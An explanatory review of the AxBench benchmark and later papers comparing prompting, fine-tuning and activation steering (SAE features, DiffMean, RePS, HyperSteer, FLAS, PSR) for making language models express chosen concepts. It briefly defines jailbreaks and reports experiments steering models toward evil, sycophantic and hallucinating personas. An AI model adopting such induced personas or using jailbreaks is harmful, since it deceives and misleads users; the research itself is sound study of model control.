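# AxBench and the debate over whether steering language models beats prompting and fine-tuning

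## What did AxBench compare, and how did it keep score?

AxBench is a benchmark that tests whether a method can make a language model bring a chosen concept into its answers while still answering the question in readable prose. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering, which edits the model's internal state, on this task. No earlier benchmark had compared the three directly.

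### Three ways to change an answer

Suppose a developer wants a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every reply. The simplest way is prompting, which means placing an instruction ahead of the user's question. The developer can also fine-tune the model by training it on many answers that mention the bridge, which adjusts its weights (the billions of stored numbers that determine how it computes) until such answers become likely. Activation steering, which AxBench calls representation steering, changes the numbers the model computes on its way to each word, without changing the question or the weights.

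A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vectors and passes them to the next, and after the last layer the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. The vectors between layers are the model's activations. Gemma-2-2B, the smaller of the two Google models in AxBench, has 26 layers, and each token's activation at each layer is a list of 2,304 numbers.

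Much interpretability research, the study of the inner workings of neural networks, suggests that many concepts correspond to directions in this space of activations. If so, adding a vector that points in a concept's direction, called a steering vector, should push the output toward that concept. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, made one by subtracting a model's activations on the word "Hate" from its activations on "Love". When they applied a similar vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, an older model, over 90% of the continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it.

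Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are another source of steering vectors. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns, without a preset list of features, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few active features out of many thousands. Each feature has its own direction, and another language model usually labels it by looking at the texts that activate it. In May 2024, Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* demonstration let the public use, for 24 hours, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which researchers had turned up a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked how to spend $10, the altered model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic stressed that it had not used a system prompt asking the model to play a part, or fine-tuning, which it described as making a new black box to tweak the old one.

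Researchers hoped steering would avoid some of the weaknesses of prompting and fine-tuning. *AxBench* (2025) lists several: jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model ignore its instructions or safety training) and further training can get around these methods, they depend on the quality of the data, and it is hard to see what they have changed inside the model. Turner and colleagues also argued that fine-tuning can damage a model's general performance, and that prompts may be unable to bring out some abilities. For example, a model that has learned from eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians might be able to write eloquent mathematics, yet assign it such a low probability that no prompt produces it. Steering might activate the eloquence and the mathematics together.

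Some early evidence supported the hope. Turner and colleagues used a steering vector to lower the toxicity score of the model OPT from 0.134 to 0.112, while the prompting baseline, taken from earlier work, scored 0.200. But OPT is an older model without the instruction training that makes prompts work well today, and they left out fine-tuning to focus on lighter interventions. Later tests of steering mostly covered a few methods at a small scale, and AxBench was designed to fill that gap.

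### Building the test

AxBench uses four sites, each a single layer of one model: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Both models are the versions trained to follow instructions. Each site has its own list of 500 concepts, which Wu and colleagues took from the machine-written labels of SAE features at the same layer. Some concepts are topics, such as "words related to fishing activities and experiences", while others describe code, numbers or punctuation. How well the labels fit the features affects how one reads the SAE results.

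For each concept, a language model then writes 144 training examples. Half are positive examples, which answer ordinary instructions and incorporate the concept, and half are negative examples, which leave it out. Generating a dataset costs less than one cent per concept, according to Stanford NLP's *AxBench* code repository. The methods that need training data learn from these examples. The SAEs do not need them because they were trained beforehand, without targeting any particular concept.

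The steering test pairs each concept with ten instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a public collection of everyday requests to chatbots. The instructions need not relate to the concept. The model answers each one with the method switched on, writing up to 128 tokens, or somewhat under a hundred words.

Most steering methods have a steering factor, which sets how strongly they push the model toward a concept. If the factor is too low, the concept never appears, and if it is too high, the text becomes incoherent. The best setting differs from concept to concept, so AxBench tries 14 factors on five of the ten instructions, keeps the one with the best average score for that concept, and reports its score on the other five. The strength actually applied is the factor times the largest activation recorded for the concept, which puts directions with very different activation ranges on a comparable scale.

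Splitting the instructions this way keeps a method from getting credit for a factor that happened to suit the answers it is graded on. It also means that each concept's final score is based on only five answers. Over 500 concepts, that still makes 2,500 graded answers per method at each site, so the averages are much more reliable than the score for any single concept.

AxBench's second task is concept detection, which tests whether a method can use the model's activations to identify whether a text contains the concept. A steering vector can usually be used for this too, because the more an activation points along the vector, the more likely the concept is present. AxBench compares steering vectors with prompting and fine-tuning mainly on the steering task, and most of the later debate is about that task.

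### The methods

Nearly all the steering methods in AxBench share one operation, activation addition. If h is the activation of a token at the chosen layer, w the steering vector and α the strength, the model carries on from

h′ = h + α · w

at every token. The methods differ in how they find w.

DiffMean finds it by averaging. It takes the activations of all tokens in the positive examples, H⁺, and of all tokens in the negative ones, H⁻, and subtracts one mean from the other:

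w = mean(H⁺) − mean(H⁻)

There is nothing to optimise. Whatever the two sets have in common should cancel out, but any other difference between them, such as length or style, stays in the vector.

ReFT-r1, the method that Wu and colleagues introduced alongside the benchmark, learns its vector by gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks. It asks one direction to do two jobs. For detection, it gives each token the value

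a = max(0, h · w)

where h · w is large when the activation points along w. For steering during training, it adds the same w with a strength equal to the average of the k largest detection values in the text:

h′ = h + mean(top-k a) · w

Training then adjusts w to maximize the probability of the positive example's answer under this edit. It also penalizes detection values outside the top k, which keeps the detector near zero on most tokens. At test time, the chosen factor and maximum activation set the edit's strength instead. DiffMean does not adjust its vector based on how it affects the model's output.

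Steering with an SAE feature takes less work still. The method looks up the feature whose label supplied the concept, takes the direction that the SAE uses to write that feature back into the activation, and adds it as above. An appendix also considers clamping, which fixes the feature's value at a target t whatever the text:

h′ = h + (t − a) · w

Here a is the feature's current value, so the push is smaller where the feature is already active, whereas plain addition applies the same push everywhere. The benchmark also includes linear probes, principal component analysis and linear artificial tomography, three other ways of extracting a direction from labelled or contrasting text.

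AxBench compares steering with prompting and three forms of fine-tuning. For prompting, another language model writes an instruction telling the model to include the concept, and AxBench places it before the user's request. Prompting has no steering factor to tune. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's weights on examples of the wanted behaviour. LoRA, a widely used version that takes fewer resources, freezes the original weights and learns small additions to them, each the product of two thin matrices. After training, the additions can be merged into the weights, so the altered model takes no more compute to run than the original.

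LoReFT is the odd one out. *ReFT* (2024), which introduced it, presented it as a replacement for LoRA and similar methods, and AxBench duly files it under fine-tuning. Yet LoReFT changes no weights at all. It edits activations:

h′ = h + Rᵀ(W·h + b − R·h)

The rows of R are a few directions in activation space, four in AxBench's version. R·h gives the activation's current coordinates along those directions, W·h + b gives the target coordinates, and the edit moves the activation to the target. Training sets R, W and b. Plain activation addition is a special case of LoReFT. When W equals R, the two terms containing h cancel, leaving h′ = h + Rᵀb, which adds the same vector to every activation.

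A LoReFT edit can vary with the activation it is applied to, whereas a steering vector pushes every activation in the same direction. LoReFT also has more parameters to train. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), a later paper on training steering vectors, counts 2rn + 1 parameters for a ReFT method of rank r on activations of length n, and n + 1 for a steering vector. At rank 4, the ReFT method has about eight times as many, or some 18,400 against 2,300 for one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

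So the division between steering and fine-tuning is partly a matter of labels. ReFT-r1 counts as steering although it learns from example answers by gradient descent, much as LoRA does, and LoReFT counts as fine-tuning although it works on activations. When LoReFT beats DiffMean, that is evidence that a larger and better-trained edit works better, but it is little evidence about whether it is better to intervene on weights or activations. Prompting is the only method in the comparison that is clearly different, since it needs no access to the model's internals.

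### The steering score

A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, gives each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2. The concept rating is 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it appears only minimally or awkwardly, and 2 if the answer fully incorporates it. The other two ratings measure how closely the answer relates to the instruction and how fluent it is. Each rating is a separate request that includes only the information needed for it. The fluency request, for example, includes neither the instruction nor the concept.

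The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, that is, three divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. Ratings of 1, 1 and 2 give 3 / (1 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.2. If any rating is 0, the score is 0. Among the sample answers in *AxBench*, a prompted answer received the first set of ratings and one steered with an SAE feature received the second.

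An ordinary average would give 1.33 to a fluent, helpful answer that ignores the concept, with ratings of 0, 2 and 2. Doing nothing would then look like a fairly good steering method. The harmonic mean gives that answer 0, and it also gives no credit to a model that just repeats the name of the bridge.

It also means that, with whole-number ratings, a single answer can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. If a method averages 0.5, at least half of its answers scored 0 because they failed outright on at least one count.

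The ratings are lenient in one respect. The instruction judge checks whether the answer is on the topic of the request and ignores how informative it is, so a steered answer can be wrong or useless and still get a 2. The score measures whether a model can work in a concept and stay on the subject, but the three ratings don't establish whether the model is still as capable as before.

Some concepts turn up in ordinary answers, so a model can score above zero without steering. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, October 2026) applied AxBench's scoring rule to 50 AxBench concepts and found that unsteered models scored 0.164 (Llama-3.1-8B), 0.159 (Qwen3-8B) and 0.169 (Gemma-2-9B). By the arithmetic above, between 8% and 17% of the unsteered answers scored above zero, probably because the concepts include punctuation marks, prepositions and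 recommendations, which are hard to avoid. A method that averages 0.2 on this scale has therefore achieved very little. These scores do not carry over exactly to the original benchmark, because two of the three models were different, the judge was Qwen2.5-32B and answers could run to 300 tokens.

Xenos and colleagues also had 23 people rate 296 of the answers. The raters and the judge ranked the study's five methods in the same order but disagreed about fluency. The raters gave 77% of the answers full marks for fluency, while the judge gave a 1 to well over half. A fluency rating of 1 caps an answer's overall score at 1.5, so a strict judge can lower the scores of text that most readers would find acceptable.

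The same paper's main results on the AxBench concepts, like those of AxBench itself, have no minimum for fluency or instruction-following, so a method may trade some quality for more of the concept. In an appendix, the paper reports results with a minimum rating for both, using only the concepts on which every method could meet it. The table gives the average gain over the unsteered model for three methods. CCS, the paper's own method, removes from a DiffMean-like vector whatever other concepts share. Its two strongest rivals are Linear-AcT, which shifts and rescales activations across several layers, and PCA, which steers along the directions in which a concept's activations vary most.

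| Minimum rating | CCS | Linear-AcT | PCA | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | +404% | +198% | +193% | 50 |
| 1.0 | +368% | +182% | +180% | 50 |
| 1.2 | +303% | +162% | +138% | 50 |
| 1.4 | +193% | +128% | +96% | 45 |
| 1.5 | +184% | +138% | +119% | 32 |
| 1.6 | +91% | +74% | +87% | 11 |
| 1.7 | – | – | – | 0 |

A minimum of 1.0 has almost no effect. Above that, the lead of CCS over the next-best method shrinks from 186 percentage points to 46 at a minimum of 1.5, and to 4 at 1.6. According to the paper's text, the order of the methods never changes, but in its figures PCA overtakes Linear-AcT at 1.6. That row is weak evidence because only 11 concepts remain in it. The rows up to 1.2 are more informative because they still include all 50 concepts, and by 1.2 the gap between CCS and Linear-AcT has already fallen by a third. So part of a large lead on the ungated score comes from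 answers that express the concept clearly but are written less well as a result.

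## What did AxBench find, and did it treat sparse autoencoders fairly?

Prompting had the highest average steering score in AxBench, and SAE features scored less than a fifth of that. The table gives the scores for each layer of the two Gemma models, on a scale of 0 to 2.

| Model and layer | Prompting | LoReFT | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | ReFT-r1 | DiffMean | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
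| 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.701 | 0.637 | 0.637 | 0.633 | 0.297 | 0.177 |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.722 | 0.714 | 0.641 | 0.509 | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.777 | – | 0.602 | 0.630 | 0.322 | 0.191 |
| 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.764 | – | 0.580 | 0.401 | 0.158 | 0.140 |
| Average | 0.894 | 0.741 | 0.676 | 0.615 | 0.543 | 0.239 | 0.165 |

To save computing power, Wu and colleagues ran full fine-tuning only on the 2B model and only for 20 of the 500 concepts, so the average for full fine-tuning is not comparable with the others.

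Prompting's lead over LoReFT in the averages comes from the larger of the two models. On the 2B model, both methods score about 0.71, but on the 9B model, prompting scores 1.07 and LoReFT 0.77. Larger models generally follow instructions better, which helps prompting. Two models from one family are too few to show whether the gap keeps growing with size.

The rest of the ranking depends on the layer. ReFT-r1 beat LoRA at layer 20 of the 9B model and came within 0.004 of it at layer 10 of the 2B model, but it clearly lost at the later layer in both models. DiffMean's lead over SAE features was 0.12 to 0.13 at the earlier layers and under 0.03 at the later ones.

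Win rates show the same thing. A method's win rate is the share of concepts on which it beats the SAE feature, with a tie counted as half a win. In the table in *AxBench*, prompting has a win rate of 94.5%, ReFT-r1 81.8% and DiffMean 58.7%, though the paper's text gives 88.0% for ReFT-r1 and 61.6% for DiffMean. At layer 31 of the 9B model, DiffMean's win rate was only 52.2%, barely above even.

SAE features scored higher at steering than linear artificial tomography, principal component analysis, linear probes and a plain trained steering vector, whose scores ranged from 0.127 down to 0.026. Wu and colleagues chose the training settings for such methods by how well the methods detected concepts, which may have made them worse at steering.

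The methods ranked differently on detection. AxBench measures detection by AUROC, the probability that a method scores a random text containing the concept higher than a random text without it. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect detection 1. DiffMean scored 0.942, about level with linear probes and ReFT-r1. Prompting, which here means asking a language model to rate how present the concept is, scored 0.929, and SAE features scored 0.695. The test was fairly easy, because a classifier that only counts words reached 0.914. The results still show that a good detector can be a poor steering vector, since linear probes scored 0.940 for detection and 0.098 for steering.

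For every steering method, models followed the instruction less well as the steering factor rose. In one *AxBench* example, the 9B model has to explain natural selection while ReFT-r1 steers it toward "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". At a factor of 0.2, the model gives an ordinary explanation without the concept. At 1.0, it describes evolution as a joyful dance in a meadow, and at 1.2 it writes about picnics and laughter instead of natural selection.

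### The trouble with the labels

Every concept in AxBench is the label of an existing SAE feature, which gives the SAE method an advantage only if the label describes what the feature does. The other methods learn from examples written to fit the label, so they can succeed even when it describes the feature badly. The SAE method steers with the feature itself, but the judge compares the result with the label.

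The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features. Two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, wrote most of them. Wu and colleagues concede that the labels lean toward individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts, and that this explains at least part of the SAEs' poor performance.

Two other possible explanations for the SAEs' low scores are weaker. The SAEs for the 2B model were trained on its base version, but AxBench steers the instruction-trained version. The versions matched for the 9B model, yet its SAE scores were about as low. AxBench also steers by addition, whereas Anthropic's researchers usually clamp the feature. When Wu and colleagues tried clamping, the average score fell from 0.165 to 0.088.

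AxBench also tried ignoring the label and picking the feature that best detected the concept in the training examples. Detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly to 0.157. If the label had been the only problem, a feature that detects the concept should have steered better.

### Choosing features by what they do to the output

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) offered an explanation based on the difference between input features, which respond to patterns in the text a model reads, and output features, which affect what it writes. A feature's label usually comes from the texts that activate it, so the label describes what the feature responds to. In one of the paper's examples, a feature responds to the word "primary", and turning it up strongly makes the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". The words another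 feature promotes have no measurable connection to the words that activate it, but turning it up makes the model write about hair.

Their output score measures this second kind of effect. They first find the words a feature favours with the logit lens, a tool that passes a direction from inside the model through its final step, where activations become scores for each possible token. The 20 tokens with the highest scores represent the feature. They then give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and turn the feature up by ten times the largest feature activation on that text. Among the 20 tokens, they take the one that the model now ranks highest as its next token. If r is its rank, p its probability and |V| the number of tokens in the vocabulary, then

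P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

The output score is P with the feature turned up minus P without it. After a neutral opening, P without the feature turned up is close to zero, so a single run of the model is enough. Because the vocabulary is large, the term in brackets stays close to 1 for any likely token, so the score is effectively a probability. A score near 1 means the feature can, almost by itself, make the model produce one of the words it promotes.

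High output scores were mostly confined to later layers, and few features scored high on both the input and output sides. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with output scores of at least 0.9, steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained 1.1 to 1.4 favoured words on average, up from 0.5 to 0.6. That result is partly built in, because the filter and the test use the same 20 tokens. AxBench provides a more independent test, and they ran it on the 9B model:

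| SAE steering on the 9B model | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Published in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Rerun by Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but that compares their filtered scores with the ones published in AxBench. Filtering multiplied the scores from their own unfiltered rerun by 1.9 at layer 20 and by only 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, three quarters of the rise over the published score came before any filtering.

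Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain why the rerun scored higher. They drew instructions from other datasets for most concepts and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o mini. They also averaged each of the three ratings over five answers and then combined the averages, whereas AxBench combines the ratings for each answer and then averages over answers. This change can raise a score but never lower it. For example, if one answer contains the concept but ignores the instruction, with ratings of 2, 0 and 2, and another does the reverse, with 0, 2 and 2, both score 0 under AxBench's rule. Under Arad and colleagues' rule, the average ratings are 1, 1 and 2, which combine to give 1.2.

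The rival methods did not get the same treatment, since their scores came straight from AxBench. Those scores also covered all 500 concepts at each layer, whereas the filter drops concepts whose features have low output scores. In the sample of features from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 already removed about 60%. Filtered SAE features beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31, by 0.470 to 0.401, but the two scores cover different sets of concepts and were produced under different scoring. For layer 20, the paper puts SAE features at 90.7% of the best steering method's performance. That percentage is consistent with using LoRA's score of 0.602 as the baseline, but ReFT-r1 was the best steering method there, at 0.630, which lowers the figure to 86.7%. Prompting still scored about twice as high as the filtered SAE features at both layers.

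Dropping features is reasonable for someone who can choose among many concepts and wants one that works, but it does not help a developer who needs a particular concept whose feature failed the filter.

In *From Input to Output* (September 2026), Liu, Li and colleagues took this drawback into account. For each filter, they computed the average steering score of the remaining concepts at every level of coverage, the share of concepts that the filter keeps. They then compared the areas under the resulting curves. Both filters chose among the same steered answers for 500 concepts at layer 20 of the 2B model, and the same judge scored the answers.

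Liu and colleagues' own filter uses an AI agent that investigates what activates each feature and what turning it up does. Its area was 23.2% above the unfiltered score of 0.140 and 30.5% above the area for the output-score filter, which implies that filtering by output score did about 6% worse than not filtering at all. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the test on the 9B model and say that their result does not disprove the earlier one, but the benefit of output-score filtering evidently does not carry over to every model and setup. Even the 23% gain from their own filter brings the score to only about 0.17, compared with 0.731 for prompting at the same site in AxBench.

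Their study supports the diagnosis more than the remedy. Of the 215 features whose inputs and outputs the agent could both reliably describe, 70.7% had different input and output meanings. One feature responded to tourism and promoted the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. A label based on what it responds to would be a poor guide to the effect of steering with it.

### Choosing concepts that fit the features

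In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the machine-written labels with tags that people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on a sports question. For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which an SAE feature was active, and they treated a high share as a prediction that the post had a given tag. They scored these predictions with F1, which is high when a feature finds most posts with the tag and few without it. They adjusted F1 so that they could compare common tags with rare ones.

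Next they removed tags that appeared on fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. They steered the 9B model at layers 17 and 32, neither of which AxBench had used, and developed the method without using layer 17.

In several forums, SAE features scored roughly 0.6, about the same as LoRA had in AxBench, but prompting still scored higher. The claim in the paper's subtitle that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines" therefore holds for AxBench's published DiffMean score but not for prompting, the simplest baseline.

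The concepts were also easier. Prompting scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on the Neuronpedia labels, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model may understand the simpler tags better. So part of the SAEs' improvement probably comes from the change of concepts. Part also seems to come from the choice of features, since the features their method chose still steered better than random ones on the Neuronpedia labels. With the new tags, SAE steering scored nearly as high as prompting on the concept rating alone, which suggests that most of the remaining gap lies in fluency and following the instruction.

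This result is compatible with AxBench's failed attempt to choose features by detection. AxBench had to use the best-matching feature for each concept on a fixed list, even when the match was poor. Jørgensen and Hansen could search many features and tags and keep only the pairs that matched best. Filtering by output score helped only modestly, so well-matched labels accounted for much of what Arad and colleagues had attributed to output effects. The method has not generalized far, though, as Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with its SAEs.

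One of their two weaker criticisms of AxBench is that it used one steering factor for all features, while they chose a factor for each. But *AxBench* describes choosing the factor "independently for every concept", so choosing a factor for each feature cannot explain their higher scores.

Jørgensen and Hansen also found mistakes by the judge. It gave a concept rating of 0 to a steered answer about horses when the concept was "cavalry", and to code with a comment in Spanish when the concept was "spain". But three of their four examples also had a 0 for fluency or for following the instruction, so the overall score would have been 0 anyway. In a small trial, Danish students rated some answers more generously than the judge did, but Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear evidence that the judge favoured one method over another.

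### What better selection costs

SAE steering can use more than one feature. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, studied methods that combine at least a hundred features into one vector. These methods rank features by how differently they behave on examples with and without the wanted behaviour, then take the highest-ranked ones. Replacing half of the top 100 with random features from ranks 50 to 150 sometimes worked better, so the ranking had not found the best set. One reason is that SAEs often split a concept among several similar features, some of which rank low.

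Adding features that resemble the top ones usually helped a little. For reducing toxic output on Gemma-2-2B, the gains ranged from 0.02 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the ranking method. The combined features also outperformed a mean-difference vector, which is much like DiffMean. Even without the added similar features, the best combination succeeded at reducing toxicity on Llama-2-7B 80.8% of the time, compared with 67.9% for the mean-difference vector. This reverses the order in AxBench, although the task is different and the comparison covers only steering methods.

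These improvements rely on labelled data, which weakens one of the main arguments for SAEs, that they find features without it. Jørgensen and Hansen need posts that people have tagged, and the methods that combine features need contrasting examples. A developer who already has such data can average it into a DiffMean vector or train ReFT-r1 directly. The data is cheap to generate, and in *AxBench* ReFT-r1's performance levelled off before it had used all 144 examples. It is therefore fairer to compare an SAE that uses labelled data with a supervised method given the same data, and nobody has yet shown SAE features beating ReFT-r1 in such a comparison on AxBench's concepts.

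The output score avoids this problem because it needs no examples of the concept. It takes about six seconds per feature on one graphics processor, according to Arad and colleagues, or about 27 hours for an SAE with 16,000 features. SAEs also remain useful when researchers do not know which concepts to look for, since supervised methods need someone to name the concept first. AxBench did not test that use. It was a fair test of choosing a feature by its Neuronpedia label and amplifying it, but its results probably understate what well-chosen features can do.

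## Can activation steering now match prompting and fine-tuning?

In *AxBench*, prompting came first, fine-tuning second and steering last. Since then, three steering methods have scored higher than prompting on the benchmark's measure, though one did so only narrowly and only for concepts it had trained on. All three learn from example answers instead of relying on SAE features. Broader tests still mostly favour prompting, largely because strong steering damages the rest of the answer more than prompting does.

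### Training on preferences

ReFT-r1 and the fine-tuning methods in AxBench are trained to make example answers more likely. Chatbot developers usually add a stage of preference training, which shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same request. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) suspected that steering lagged because its training did not include such comparisons. Most of these researchers had also worked on AxBench.

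Their method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), uses pairs of answers to one instruction. One answer, y_c, contains the concept and the other, y, does not. With the steering vector switched on, RePS computes

Δ = (β / |y_c|) · log p(y_c) − (1 / |y|) · log p(y)

where |y_c| and |y| are the lengths of the answers in tokens and p is the probability that the steered model gives them. Training pushes Δ up, so it rewards the vector for making the concept answer likely and the ordinary answer unlikely. The weight β is the gap between the two log-probabilities in the unsteered model, or 1 if the gap is smaller than that. It puts more weight on the concept answer when the model would hardly ever write it unaided. A second term prepares the same vector for suppression: it removes any part of the activation that points along the vector, then rewards the ordinary answer over the other one.

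Many preference methods measure progress against a reference model, usually the original model before training, which keeps the result close to the original. BiPO, an earlier preference method for steering vectors, works this way. Wu and colleagues dropped the reference because steering is meant to produce answers the original would almost never give, such as programming advice that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. They use the unsteered model only to set β. In their tests, BiPO vectors scored at most 0.217.

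| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Vector, ordinary training | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

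The 12B and 27B models belong to the newer Gemma-3 family. Their scores cover 100 concepts instead of 500, and answers could be up to 768 tokens long instead of 128, so these scores are not comparable with those in the other columns.

A single RePS vector beat prompting at layer 10 of the 2B model, by 0.756 to 0.698, but no method beat prompting on the 9B, 12B or 27B models. The vector's score stayed at 82% or 83% of prompting's across those three larger models, with the 9B result taken at layer 20.

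On the 27B model, the vector also beat LoRA, 1.269 to 0.982. That result is weaker evidence about fine-tuning in general, because Wu and colleagues think a fuller search of training settings might raise the scores of LoRA and LoReFT. LoReFT's drop to 0.436 looks more like a training failure than a limit of the method.

Much of the improvement over AxBench came from improvements to ordinary training. Across the four Gemma-2 sites, the vector trained with the RePS preference objective averages 0.720, and the vector with ordinary training averages 0.650. The plain trained vector in AxBench averaged at most 0.127. On the two Gemma-3 models, the preference objective added only 0.011 and 0.041 over ordinary training. Unlike in AxBench, Wu and colleagues chose the training settings by how well the vector steered, and they varied the steering factor at random during training.

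### Steering from a description

Each RePS vector works for only one concept, so each new concept needs its own examples and training. In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to generate the vectors. This network starts as a copy of the steered model with some later layers removed. It takes a description of the concept and the steered model's activations on the user's request, and outputs a vector to add at layer 20.

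After training on about 16,000 concepts, HyperSteer scored 0.742 on the 2B model and 1.091 on the 9B model for concepts in its training set, just above prompting's 0.731 and 1.075. For new concepts it scored 0.608 and 0.934, while prompting scored 0.762 and 1.091. The paper's claim that HyperSteer performs on par with prompting therefore holds only for concepts in the training set. On new concepts, HyperSteer still scored higher than ReFT-r1 did in AxBench, even though ReFT-r1 used a vector trained for each concept.

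FLAS, the method that Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, introduced, also works from a description. Instead of adding one vector, it moves each token's activation in three small steps and recalculates the direction after each:

h_next = h + (T/3) · v(h, t, c)

Here v is a learned network, c is the concept description, t is the distance already covered and T is the overall strength. On new concepts, FLAS outscored prompting on both models, with 1.015 on the 2B model and 1.113 on the 9B model. It used the same T for every concept, without the per-concept tuning that AxBench allows other steering methods. Moving in a single step lowered the 2B score to 0.837.

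FLAS leads prompting by only 0.022 on the 9B model. Jin and colleagues tested 100 concepts, and they estimate that a different 100 could shift the 2B score by 0.038 in either direction, so a gap of 0.022 could easily be chance. The 2B lead of 0.253 is far too large to be chance. But they copied the prompting scores from earlier work that capped answers at 128 tokens, while they allowed FLAS up to 256. Longer answers have more room to include a concept, which may have helped FLAS.

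### Imitating a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, asked what prompting does to activations and trained a steering method to copy it. Take an answer that the model wrote with a steering prompt, and run the same text through the model twice, once with the prompt in front and once without. For each token i, the difference at a given layer is

Δᵢ = hᵢ(with prompt) − hᵢ(without prompt)

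By definition, adding Δᵢ to the unprompted activations gives the prompted ones, so any prompt amounts to an edit of the activations. When Heyman and Vandeputte prompted Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, the edits were strong on some tokens and almost absent on others. The strong edits tended to fall at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn toward or away from flattery. Ordinary steering, by contrast, changes the activations equally at every token, including those where a prompt changes almost nothing.

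Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), keeps a single steering vector w but sets its strength separately for each token:

h′ = h + α · λ(h) · w

λ(h) = max(0, h · u + b)

The second direction u and the number b are also learned. Together with the token's activation h, they determine how strongly to steer that token, with no steering when h · u + b is negative. The steering factor α scales the edit.

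The main training method minimizes the squared difference between PSR's activations and those the prompt produces. The best version on AxBench, A-PSR, does this at every layer at once. At the 2B model's layer-20 site, it scored 0.871, compared with 0.731 for prompting and 0.742 for HyperSteer. At the 9B model's layer-20 site, it scored 1.120, compared with 1.075 for prompting and 1.091 for HyperSteer.

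Four versions trained to imitate prompts show where the gain comes from:

| Strength of the push | 2B, one layer | 2B, every layer | 9B, one layer | 9B, every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every token | 0.311 | 0.783 | 0.903 | 1.053 |
| Set for each token | 0.367 | 0.871 | 0.900 | 1.120 |

Steering at every layer helped more than varying the steering strength by token. At a single layer of the 9B model, varying the strength made no difference. Heyman and Vandeputte found a likely reason in the sycophancy test. When they steered every token equally at one layer, later layers partly redistributed the effect toward the tokens that a prompt would have changed.

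The prompting scores come from the original AxBench paper and were not rerun. The A-PSR setup does seem to reproduce AxBench closely, since a uniform vector much like ReFT-r1 scored 0.504 and 0.633, against the published 0.509 and 0.630 for ReFT-r1. A more serious qualification is that A-PSR's gains over prompting came from expressing the concepts more strongly, and its answers became noticeably less relevant on the 2B model.

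A-PSR also learns from prompting, so its success doesn't support the older hope that steering could bring out abilities that no prompt can. It may beat the prompts it copies because AxBench tunes A-PSR's steering factor for each concept, which lets it steer more strongly than the original prompt does.

### Personality traits and formatting rules

Heyman and Vandeputte also steered three models toward evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas. They ran the prompting baseline themselves and adjusted the steering strength until the steered answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. With coherence matched, A-PSR expressed the traits more strongly than prompting on all three models, but the lead was large only on Qwen2.5-7B, where it scored 83.9 against 71.6 out of 100. The scores were 92.5 against 91.5 on Llama-3.2-3B and 96.4 against 95.7 on Llama-3.1-8B. A difference-of-means vector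 at one layer, much like DiffMean, scored between 28.9 and 34.8.

Formatting rules were harder. IFEval is a set of instructions that a program can check, such as dividing the answer into sections. The table gives the percentage of instructions followed. The last column shows results for the prompt combined with the single-layer version of PSR, which was trained to make the example answers likely.

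| Model | Prompting | Best steering method alone | Prompt plus PSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5 | 69.0 | 89.8 |
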